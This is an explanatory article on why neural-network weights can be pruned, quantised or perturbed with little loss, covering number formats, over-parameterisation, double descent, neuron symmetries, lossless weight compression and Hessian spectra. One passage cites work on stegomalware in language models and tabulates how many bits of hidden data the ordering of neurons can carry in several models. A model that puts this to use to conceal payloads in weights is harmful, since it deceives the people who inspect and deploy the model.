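# Parameter redundancy in neural networks: why weights can be pruned, quantised or perturbed without loss

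## Weights, number formats and over-parameterised networks

Parameter redundancy means that a neural network's weights can be changed without much change in what the network does. A neural network is a mathematical function, and its weights, or parameters, are the many constants that training adjusts. After training, an engineer can often delete a large share of the weights (pruning), round each one to a few bits (quantisation) or shift them all slightly at random, and the network's answers stay almost the same. Some changes to the weights leave the output identical for every possible input, but most of the redundancy is approximate. Both kinds affect how much memory a model needs, how badly a few corrupted bits can damage it and how much unrelated data somebody could hide inside it.

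### One layer and its loss

The basic unit of a network is a layer that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, y, by the rule y = Wx. W is a table of weights with one row per output and one column per input. With three inputs and two outputs the layer has six weights, and its first output is

y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃

so each weight sets how strongly one input counts towards one output. Between layers the network applies a simple non-linear step, often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step a stack of layers would collapse into a single table. A large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, consists mostly of such tables, with thousands of rows and columns each.

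Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the data. Suppose the input is x = (2, 1, 3), the right first output is 1, and the first row of W currently holds (0.5, −1, 0). The layer returns 0. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (0 − 1)² = 1, and its derivatives with respect to the three weights are −4, −2 and −6. Raising any of the three weights would therefore lower the loss, the third most of all. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its derivative. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write the rule as

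θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for all the derivatives of the loss and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. With η = 0.01 the row becomes (0.54, −0.98, 0.06), the output rises to 0.28 and the loss falls to 0.52. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples (hence "stochastic" gradient descent), and training repeats the step a great many times.

Even this one row is redundant. The single example requires only that 2w₁ + w₂ + 3w₃ = 1, which is one equation in three unknowns, so a plane of weight settings satisfies it. For example, adding (1, −2, 0) to the row doesn't change the output for this input.

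A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to each actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports that an ordinary model with 238 million parameters reached a perplexity of 14.65 after training on 12.5 billion tokens, and 12.15 after 100 billion.

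Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits, which links it to compression. The entropy of a source, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is the minimum average number of bits per symbol needed to store its output without loss. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, comes very close to this limit if it has the right probabilities. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a language model can supply those probabilities, so that each token takes −log₂ p bits. A perplexity of 12.15 corresponds to 3.6 bits per token, so anyone who has the model can store similar text at about that rate. Data and weights can then both be measured in bits.

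### How a computer stores a weight

Computers usually keep weights as floating-point numbers. *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) gives the standard form:

x = (−1)ˢ × m × 2ᵉ

The sign bit s is 0 or 1. The exponent e is a whole number that fixes the size of x to within a factor of two. The significand m lies between 1 and 2 and gives the remaining digits. Because m normally starts with a 1, the format stores only the part after the point, called the mantissa. The number 0.1, for example, is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, and no binary format with a finite mantissa can store 1.6 exactly. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps within it.

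Number formats differ in how they divide their bits. *Hawkeye* (2026) lists the layouts of the common 32-bit and 16-bit types and one 8-bit type, *Golden Ruler* (2026) gives the largest values of both 8-bit types, and *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes the 4-bit integer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these details.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest finite value | 0.1 becomes | 8 billion weights occupy |
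|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.100000001 | 32 GB |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.09998 | 16 GB |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.1001 | 16 GB |
| FP8, E4M3 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.1016 | 8 GB |
| FP8, E5M2 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.0938 | 8 GB |
| FP4, E2M1 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 0 without a scale | 4 GB plus scales |
| INT4 | whole numbers from −8 to 7 | 7 | 0 without a scale | 4 GB plus scales |

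BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so it keeps FP32's range but loses precision. FP16 has more precision than BF16 but less range. The smaller formats are named after their exponent and mantissa bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) proposed two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, and recommended E4M3 for weights and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), representatives of AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA made the two formats into a common specification in 2023.

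Four bits can represent only sixteen values, such as the integers from −8 to 7. Few networks have weights that fall on these integers, so a group of weights shares a scale factor that multiplies the stored integers. With a scale of 0.02, the stored integer 5 represents 0.1, its neighbours represent 0.08 and 0.12, and every weight in the group is coarsely rounded to one of sixteen values between −0.16 and 0.14.

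The bits of a single weight also differ greatly in importance. Flipping the last mantissa bit of a BF16 weight changes its value by less than 1%, while flipping the top exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸.

### What "over-parameterised" means

A network is over-parameterised for a given training set if it has more parameters than it needs to fit that set exactly. The interpolation threshold is the smallest network size at which an exact fit is possible. This threshold depends on the training set, so the same network can be far above it for fifty thousand photographs and far below it for a billion.

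*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that 2n + d parameters, suitably arranged in a two-layer network, are enough to fit any n target values exactly, where each of the n examples has d input numbers. The network first projects the examples onto a line, using d weights, so that each lands at a different position. It then places one ReLU unit just before each position. A unit outputs zero for every example to its left, so going from left to right, each new unit can correct the output at the next example without changing the earlier ones. These units take n thresholds and n output weights.

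The same paper contains the experiment that made over-parameterisation famous. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels no longer had any relation to the images. They then trained standard image networks on this data without changing the settings. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, trained without the usual measures against overfitting, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on new images, which is about chance. Trained the same way on the true labels, it reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on new images. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training data perfectly when the images were replaced with pure noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million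 images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

For CIFAR-10 the theorem requires about 102,000 parameters, a sixteenth of what the small Inception had. The surplus looks even larger in bits. Each random label, chosen from ten classes, carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so all the labels together contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight in the small Inception.

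The result was a problem for the classical theory of learning, which explains good performance on new data by limits on what a class of models can fit. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, the theory can't easily be rescued by assuming that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple subset of the functions the network could represent, because gradient descent should then have failed to fit the random labels.

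### Double descent, and why the surplus does little harm

Adding parameters to a network that can already memorise its training data can lower its error on new data. Textbooks used to draw this error as a U-shaped curve that falls while the model is too simple, then rises once the model can fit accidents of the sample. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the curve to larger models. They fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with a two-layer network whose first layer stayed random, and varied the number of features. The test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could first fit every example but had no predictive ability. Past the peak, the error fell again and ended up below the lowest point of the U. They called this double descent and saw the same shape in fully trained two-layer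 networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, before it had that name. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that Nakkiran and colleagues found it thirty years later in convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Morris and colleagues, measuring information in bits, have since found that the turning point in their language models came when the training data began to contain more information than the model could memorise.

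At the threshold there is roughly only one way to fit the data, and it is usually contorted. The second descent happens because there are many ways to fit the data beyond the threshold, and gradient descent does not choose among them at random. The row of three weights from earlier shows how it chooses. Each step adds a multiple of the input (2, 1, 3) to the row, so if training starts from zero, the row always remains a multiple of (2, 1, 3). The only such multiple that solves the equation is (2, 1, 3)/14, which is also the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The row (−1, 0, 1) fits the example just as well, but its norm is about five times as large, and gradient descent from zero cannot reach it. Zhang and colleagues gave this argument for linear models in general.

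Small weights tend to produce smooth functions. Belkin and colleagues fit a curve through ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the second was visibly smoother, and its norm was about 159, compared with about 695 for the first. Lavie and colleagues fit polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve. They found that once there are more terms than samples, gradient descent fits as much as possible with low-degree terms and uses high-degree terms sparingly, to absorb the noise. The number of terms has to be chosen carefully when it is smaller than the number of samples, but almost any large number works above that threshold.

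A second argument does not rely on gradient descent. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) considers functions written as strings of C random bits, in a code where everything after an end marker is ignored. A function whose description takes only k bits leaves the other C − k bits free, so 2^(C−k) of the strings produce it. Far more strings therefore produce a simple function than a complicated one. This advantage disappears in a code without spare bits. If the weights of real networks behave similarly, a random setting that fits the data will probably compute a simple function. Wilson reports experiments in which drawing weights at random until the loss was low gave results competitive with ordinary training.

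Surplus parameters also make a network easier to train. The loss of a deep network is non-convex, so gradient descent could get stuck in a poor local minimum. Lavie and colleagues describe the prevailing view that such minima are rare in very many dimensions, because nearly every stationary point still has some direction in which the loss decreases. They add a conjecture that the good solutions of over-parameterised networks form large connected regions, which are easy to reach. There are proofs that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss for some over-parameterised networks, but real networks often train well even when they don't meet the conditions of the proofs.

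None of this is a finished explanation. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the norm predicts little: on handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error of a minimum-norm model while its norm rose from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to its performance on new data, so that the word "simple" is doing work that only a proof could do. Wilson thinks the theorem has existed for decades. For errors between 0 and 1 it reads

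test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network.

Wilson's mathematics is correct, and the bound holds for networks of any size. But the code for the description has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, and a network with a short description in one code may have a long one in another, which is much of Sterkenburg and colleagues' concern. The bound also does not explain why training should end at a network with a short description, and Wilson calls the stronger tendency of larger models in that direction an open question. With 50,000 examples, the bound is informative only when K is below about 144,000 bits, which for the small Inception network is less than a tenth of a bit per weight. Wilson cites a bound of this family that guarantees an error of at most 16.6%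 on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

### Predicting most weights from a few

Such a surplus should also be visible in the weight tables. Denil, Shakibi and colleagues looked for it there in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (2013), some years before the random-label experiment. In the first layer of an image network, each output has one weight per pixel, and neighbouring pixels tend to get similar weights, so there should be no need to learn them all. Denil and colleagues trained only the weights at a random subset of positions and filled in the rest by a fixed smooth interpolation. In matrix terms, they wrote W as a product UV of two thinner tables, fixed U in advance and learned V. Deeper layers have no pixel grid, so there they built U from the correlations between the outputs of the layer below.

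In the best case, the technique predicted more than 95% of a network's weights with no drop in accuracy. People quote this figure, but the other results were lower. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, learning only 25% of the weights had a negligible effect. For a single-layer method on two sets of photographs, the technique could predict somewhat more than half of the weights. It also fails if applied carelessly, since learning U and V together gave worse results than learning the full table.

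The prediction took place during training, so the learned weights could adapt to it. The experiment therefore shows that a network with far fewer free parameters can do the same job, but it does not establish whether an ordinary trained network can be reduced to those parameters afterwards. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) accepts the evidence for substantial redundancy but points out that the predictors depend on the task and come with no guarantee for a whole class of functions.

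### Language models have more data than they can hold

All these experiments used networks with many more parameters than training examples. Large language models have no such excess, so it does not explain why they can be compressed. Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers 257 models and finds a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. (These are models that use all their parameters on every token.) Older models had far less data for their size, but still at least as many tokens as parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1 to 2 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and Gopher.

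The definition depends on what counts as an exact fit. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the lowest possible training loss belongs to a model that returns, for every context in the data, the frequencies with which each token followed it there. Most long passages occur once, so for them this model would recite the next token, making it a copy of the training data. The language model in that study matched these frequencies almost exactly on 20% of a sample of contexts.

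The 8 billion weights cannot store a full copy of the training text. In BF16 they occupy 16 gigabytes. Even at one bit per token, less than the 3.6 bits per token that the small model above needed, 15 trillion tokens would fill about 1.9 terabytes, more than a hundred times as much. The real gap is wider because a network cannot use all 16 bits of a weight for storage; Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

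Such a model is therefore not over-parameterised in the classical sense. Wilson says the same of many language models, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) places language modelling in the under-parameterised regime, where a network has too few dimensions to keep all its skills apart. Lavie and colleagues recommend the over-parameterised regime for costly language models because, they say, it needs less tuning, but they define that regime as having far more parameters than training samples, and the 8-billion-parameter model is nowhere near it. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) seems to give a better picture by describing training on text as lossy compression, in which the model keeps what helps to predict the next token and discards the rest.

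Even so, these models compress well. Engineers routinely round their weights from 16 bits to 4 with only a small rise in perplexity, and delete a fair share of them as well. This is puzzling because a network that lacked the capacity to retain most of its training data would seem to have none to spare.

Part of the answer may be that the classical count compares the number of weights with the number of examples, but doesn't measure how precisely each weight has to be set. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) supports this with a proof that, in sufficiently wide networks of a simple type, a fixed fraction of the weights can be set to zero, or the weights can be rounded to a few values, with an error that shrinks as the layers get wider. The proof makes some assumptions about the size of the weights but none about the data,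 so at least in these networks, width alone is enough to produce redundancy, however much data was used in training. The theorem does not settle whether the same is true of language models, which are more complicated.

### Three meanings of "without loss"

Whether a compressed network has lost anything depends on the standard of comparison. The strictest standard requires the compressed network to return the same numbers as the original for every possible input. Only changes that exploit exact redundancy meet this standard, and rounding or deleting weights almost never does.

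The usual standard is an equal average score, meaning the same loss, perplexity or accuracy over a set of test examples. This is much weaker than requiring the same output on every input, since two models that each answer 90% of the questions correctly can disagree on up to a fifth of them. The choice of standard also affects what one can prove. El Cheairi and colleagues bound the average loss, and they point out that an earlier analysis, which required the pruned network to stay close to the original on every input up to a given size, could justify deleting only a vanishing fraction of the weights.

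The third standard, equal ability on every task, is probably what most users understand by compression "without loss". An average score can almost completely hide a failure on one task. If compression lowers a model's score on one of fifty tests from 80 to 30 and raises the other forty-nine by about one point each, the average stays about the same. Perplexity is no more sensitive to rare failures. If compression cuts the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.001 at one position in every ten thousand, perplexity rises only from 12.15 to 12.16, even though the model now gets that token wrong, and it is perhaps the one digit that mattered in a calculation.

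## Redundancy that can be removed with no change in behaviour

Some of a network's redundancy is exact, meaning that removing it leaves the network's function unchanged, and one can calculate its size in bits. It arises because many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and because the usual number formats use more bits for each weight than are needed to store its value.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

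Take a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Swapping two rows of W₁ together with the matching columns of W₂ changes nothing, because every output is still a sum of the same terms. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, give the general proof. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a list, and Pᵀ its transpose, which restores the old order, so that PᵀP = I. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so ReLU(Pz) = P ReLU(z), and therefore

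(W₂Pᵀ) ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Reordering the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P changes the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ to PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, which contain the same numbers in a different order. A layer of n hidden neurons has n! orderings, and all of them compute the same function.

ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and any bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (0.5, −1) and outgoing weight 4 computes the same function as one with incoming weights (2, −4) and outgoing weight 1. The size of a single weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

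Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that this list is complete in the sense that no other sufficiently smooth transformation of the whole weight space preserves the function. Sussmann showed a comparable result in 1992 for networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, according to Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. He showed that, under certain conditions, the function determines the weights up to reordering and changes of sign.

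Rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden neuron. In a network with S parameters and H hidden neurons, at most S − H independent small changes to the parameters can alter the function. The number of such changes at a given parameter setting is its functional dimension, a concept from *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022). It can be lower than S − H, and it can differ between two settings that compute the same function. For example, a neuron with zero incoming weights and a negative bias (a constant added to its input) always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls this kind of freedom, which reordering and rescaling do not account for, a "hidden symmetry". Zhao and colleagues report that such cases are rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

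Deng and colleagues also turned the two symmetries into a count of functions. Suppose one wants a list of functions such that everything the network can compute lies within a distance ε of some entry. The logarithm of the length of the shortest such list is, for small ε, at most

(S − H) log₂(1/ε) − log₂ G + a constant

where G is the product of the factorials of the layer widths. Halving the error thus costs S − H bits instead of S, and the freedom to reorder saves a further log₂ G bits, once. They proved that S − H cannot be improved in general, and that the whole expression is tight for networks with one hidden layer.

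### The same symmetries in a language model

A transformer represents each token by a list of d numbers, which its layers read and add to. One can reorder the d entries if one reorders every weight matrix that reads or writes them to match. Wood and Stringer proved that this leaves the function unchanged and moves the entries of every weight matrix. Each feed-forward layer (the part that resembles the two-layer network above) also has its own hidden units, which one can reorder independently.

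Weights can also be rescaled in Llama-style models, where a feed-forward layer multiplies each hidden value by a gate and passes the product to the next weight matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that scaling the weights that produce the hidden value by c and the weights applied to the product by 1/c leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as the gate stays fixed.

Attention heads, which move information between tokens, have much more freedom. In each head, a "value" matrix feeds an "output" matrix with no non-linear step in between, so only their product matters. Zhao and colleagues point out that one can therefore insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the head's output. In a model with d = 4,096, a head of width 128 has about a million weights in these two matrices. The inserted matrix has 128² = 16,384 free entries, or 1.6%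 as many. The "query" and "key" matrices have a similar freedom, but many models rotate queries and keys according to the token's position, which rules out most of it.

### What symmetry is worth in bits

The order of n neurons can carry log₂ n! bits of information without affecting the function, because there are n! possible orderings. Mistral 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, has 32 feed-forward layers of 14,336 hidden units. The order of the units in each layer can carry 177,267 bits, and the order of the 4,096 entries in the token list adds 43,250. Wood and Stringer computed the totals for a range of models, because an ordering can hide data or scramble data that somebody else has hidden. The last column below gives their totals divided by the parameter counts in the models' names (1.1 billion for TinyLlama).

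| Model | Hidden units per feed-forward block | Blocks | Bits in the ordering | Kilobytes | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 5,632 | 22 | 1,384,746 | 173 | 0.0013 |
| Mistral 7B | 14,336 | 32 | 5,715,794 | 714 | 0.0008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28,672 | 80 | 30,750,685 | 3,844 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 126 | 95,865,577 | 11,983 | 0.0002 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 4,608 | 133,421,332 | 16,678 | 0.0011 |

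(GPT-OSS 120B has so many blocks because each of its 36 layers contains 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts.)

The 714 kilobytes accounted for by the ordering of hidden units is about one twenty-thousandth of the size of Mistral 7B's BF16 file. The fraction is small because ordering n units accounts for log₂ n! bits, or roughly n log₂(n/e). In Mistral this comes to 12.4 bits per hidden unit, while each unit has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. As models get wider, the number of weights per unit grows in proportion to the width, but the number of bits per unit from ordering grows only with its logarithm, so symmetry under reordering is an even smaller part of the redundancy in large models than in small ones.

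Some compression methods make use of different weight settings that compute the same function. *Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a lossless code that discards the order of the neurons, saving about N log₂ N bits per hidden layer of N neurons. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes a method that searches the equivalent settings for one that an ordinary compressor can shrink further.

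Continuous symmetries allow larger savings. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) explains how to obtain them, using an idea from Hinton and van Camp (1993). The encoder uses some of the data it must send anyway to choose among equivalent weight settings. The decoder works out which setting the encoder chose and so recovers those bits. For language models whose weights have a rotational symmetry, this reduced storage by up to 5–7%, which is still small compared with what engineers save by rounding the weights.

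On a real computer, reordering can change the output slightly, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. If every sum is rounded to BF16, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because BF16 has no 257, while 1 + 1 + 256 gives 258. When Wood and Stringer randomly reordered Mistral 7B and ran it in BF16, the model's most likely next token stayed the same at 98.7% of positions. In TinyLlama, reordering changed the output less than rounding the weights to 8 bits did, and the effect disappears as the precision of the arithmetic rises. Rescaling by a power of two avoids the problem, barring overflow, because it changes only exponents.

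### Five wasted bits in every BF16 weight

Number formats account for far more exact redundancy than symmetry does. BF16 reserves 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, enough for 256 values. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, examined the weights of several language models and found that only about 40 of these values occurred, some much more often than others. The entropy of the exponent was about 2.6 bits. The sign and mantissa were nearly incompressible, and *NeuralZip* (2026) reports an entropy of about 6.97 bits for the 7-bit mantissa.

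The cause is the bell-shaped distribution of the weights. An exponent specifies only which two powers of two a weight's magnitude lies between, and most weights in a bell curve fall into a few of these intervals. The share of weights in each interval is as follows, assuming for simplicity that the standard deviation σ is a power of two.

| Size of the weight | Share of a bell curve |
|---|---|
| above 4σ | 0.006% |
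| 2σ to 4σ | 4.5% |
| σ to 2σ | 27% |
| σ/2 to σ | 30% |
| σ/4 to σ/2 | 19% |
| σ/8 to σ/4 | 10% |
| σ/16 to σ/8 | 5% |
| below σ/16 | 5%, halving with each further interval |

Large weights are extremely rare, and very small ones are rare because the intervals near zero are narrow. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate an entropy of 2.545 bits for the exponent under this curve and 10.464 bits for the whole BF16 number. Changing σ shifts all the exponents together but hardly affects their entropy, so the exponent figure is about the same for networks with large or small weights.

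Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZIPSERV*, measured exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three language models. Across 3,875 weight matrices, seven consecutive exponents covered an average of 97.1% of the weights, close to the 97.5% expected from a pure bell curve. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found somewhat less redundancy, with a total entropy of 11 to 12 bits per BF16 weight in models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

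Random numbers from a bell curve compress as well as trained weights do, so a network that starts from such numbers should already have this redundancy before it has seen any data. The redundancy is a property of the number format and is little evidence of what the network has learned.

*To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a deeper explanation, but its theorem does not hold in general. The paper argues that the noise of stochastic gradient descent drives weights towards a family of heavy-tailed distributions with a parameter α, and that the exponent entropy must lie between α/(1 + 2^−α) and α/(1 − 2^−α) bits. For α = 2, the bell-curve case, these limits are 1.6 and 2.67, which fits the measurements. For α = 1, however, the upper limit is 2 bits, while the exponent distribution that the theorem assumes has an entropy of 2.9 bits. The simple calculation from the bell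 curve is therefore the safer explanation.

### Lossless compression in practice

Entropy coding uses this unevenness to shrink the file, giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. For weights that follow a bell curve, a Huffman code would give 2-bit codes to the three most common exponents (which together cover three quarters of the weights), a 3-bit code to the next, and longer codes to the rest. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can find where each one ends. The exponent then takes 2.6 bits on average, and the sign and mantissa keep their 8 bits, so a weight needs about 10.6 bits, a third less than 16.

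Zhang, Sui and colleagues used this principle to build DFloat11, a format that needed between 10.9 and 11.5 bits per weight in fifteen models. It shrank Llama 3.1 405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, so the model can run on one server with eight 80-gigabyte processors instead of two servers. Decompression restores every weight bit for bit, so the accuracy and perplexity of the models they tested stayed exactly the same.

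Decompressing codes of varying length is slow on graphics processors, which rely on thousands of threads doing the same thing at once, because a thread can't locate its first code without extra information. Fan and colleagues found that decompressing the weights in a separate step took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long as the matrix multiplication that used them. Their own system, ZipServ, gives every weight a 3-bit label. Seven of the labels stand for the seven common exponents, and the eighth marks exceptions, which ZipServ stores in full, for an average of about 11.2 bits per weight. The processor decodes the weights just before it multiplies them, so it also fetches less data from memory, and the models ran 1.22 times as fast on average as in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Zhu and colleagues extended the method to training, where the weights change at every step and must be recompressed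 each time. On a model with 162 million parameters, this reduced memory use by 24.6% and speed by 7.2%.

More elaborate codes seem to save little more. Zhu and colleagues calculate that, for weights that follow a bell curve, coding the sign and mantissa as well saves only another 0.08 bits. *NeuralZip* reports that coding exponents in groups of four, to exploit any similarity between neighbours, lowers entropy by 0.016 to 0.429 bits per exponent.

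The saving also shrinks once a model is in a smaller format. For language models already in FP8, Yang and colleagues saved between 9.8% and 14.8%. Tan and colleagues report that some 4-bit versions occupy six to ten times their entropy, probably because crude rounding had already discarded information by sending most weights to the same few values. They found that the 4-bit and 8-bit formats with a scale for each group of weights occupy only 1.1 to 1.3 times their entropy.

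### Random-looking bits that may not matter

Engineers routinely round away 12 of the 16 bits in a BF16 weight. Better encoding can remove about five and a half of those bits without loss, and ignoring the order of the neurons can remove a thousandth of a bit. The remaining six or so are not exactly redundant, because no lossless code can remove them, so networks must be able to behave approximately the same without them.

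A network can spare bits that contain a full bit of entropy each, because entropy measures how unpredictable a bit is, not whether anything depends on it. Replacing the last three mantissa bits of every BF16 weight with random bits leaves the file exactly as incompressible as before, but changes a typical weight by only 1 or 2%, and none by more than 5.5%. The errors also partly cancel. A neuron with 4,096 inputs adds up 4,096 small errors of random sign, and their sum is typically about 64 times smaller than if they all had the same sign. The original bits may have been nearly random already, since they depend on the random starting weights and on the order in which training happened to present the data.

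## Directions in which weights can move without raising the loss

Shifting every weight of a network by about a thousandth may leave its loss almost unchanged or raise it sharply, depending on which weights go up and which go down. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, accounts for the difference. It also lets us count redundant directions, meaning combined changes to many weights, instead of redundant individual weights.

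### The quadratic estimate and its limits

Let θ be the trained weights and d a change to them, with one entry per weight. Along the straight line from θ to θ + d the loss depends on a single variable, so one can expand it as a Taylor series:

L(θ + d) = L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient, and the entry of H in row i and column j is the rate at which the derivative for weight i changes as weight j moves. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step against it would lower the loss. If d is small, the higher-order terms are also negligible, and only ½ dᵀHd remains.

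H is symmetric, so it has as many mutually perpendicular eigenvectors as the network has weights. Write cᵢ for the component of d along eigenvector i, and λᵢ for the matching eigenvalue. Then

rise in loss ≈ ½ dᵀHd = ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

A large eigenvalue marks a steep direction, and an eigenvalue near zero marks a flat one.

For example, a neuron with incoming weight a, outgoing weight b, an input of 1 and a target of 1 can have the loss (ab − 1)². At a = b = 1 the loss is zero, and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 4 for equal changes to both weights and 0 for equal but opposite changes. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0441, close to the quadratic estimate of 0.04 from the Hessian, while raising a and lowering b by 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.0001, against an estimate of zero.

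The estimate fails for larger steps. In the same example, moving to a = 2 and b = 0 gives a loss of 1, although the estimate is still zero. The loss stays constant along the curve ab = 1, which comes from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, and a straight line soon leaves that curve. The local learning coefficient, which measures how the volume of the low-loss region shrinks near a solution, by contrast depends on the higher-order terms that the Hessian leaves out. Steepness also depends on which of several equivalent settings training reached. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the neuron computes the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is about 200 instead of 4.

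A large language model's weights may also not be at a minimum of the loss on the text used to test it. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of GPT-OSS 120B on a sample of Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, so a small step either forwards or backwards along it lowers the loss on that text. They call their plot of the spectrum only indicative, since they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

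### A few steep directions and a great many flat ones

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers multiply it by a chosen vector v without writing out the matrix. To do this, Granziol and Juarev compute the gradient at θ + εv and at θ − εv, subtract, and divide by 2ε, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. The Lanczos algorithm repeats this kind of multiplication to find the largest eigenvalues and estimate how the others are distributed.

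In trained classifiers, these estimates usually show a few large eigenvalues far from a mass near zero. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight eigenvalues between 20.5 and 828.6 for a network with ten classes, while the median of the bulk was 0.0134. The loss therefore curved about 62,000 times as sharply along the top direction as along a typical one. Earlier work by Papyan attributes the large eigenvalues to the directions that separate the class averages, so a network with C classes should have C − 1 of them. That would make nine here, but the ninth came out near zero, and *Hessian Surgery* treats it as a borderline case.

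The evidence for language models is more limited. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers in the spectrum for values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. Outside that range, numerical error or excessive smoothing dominated, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

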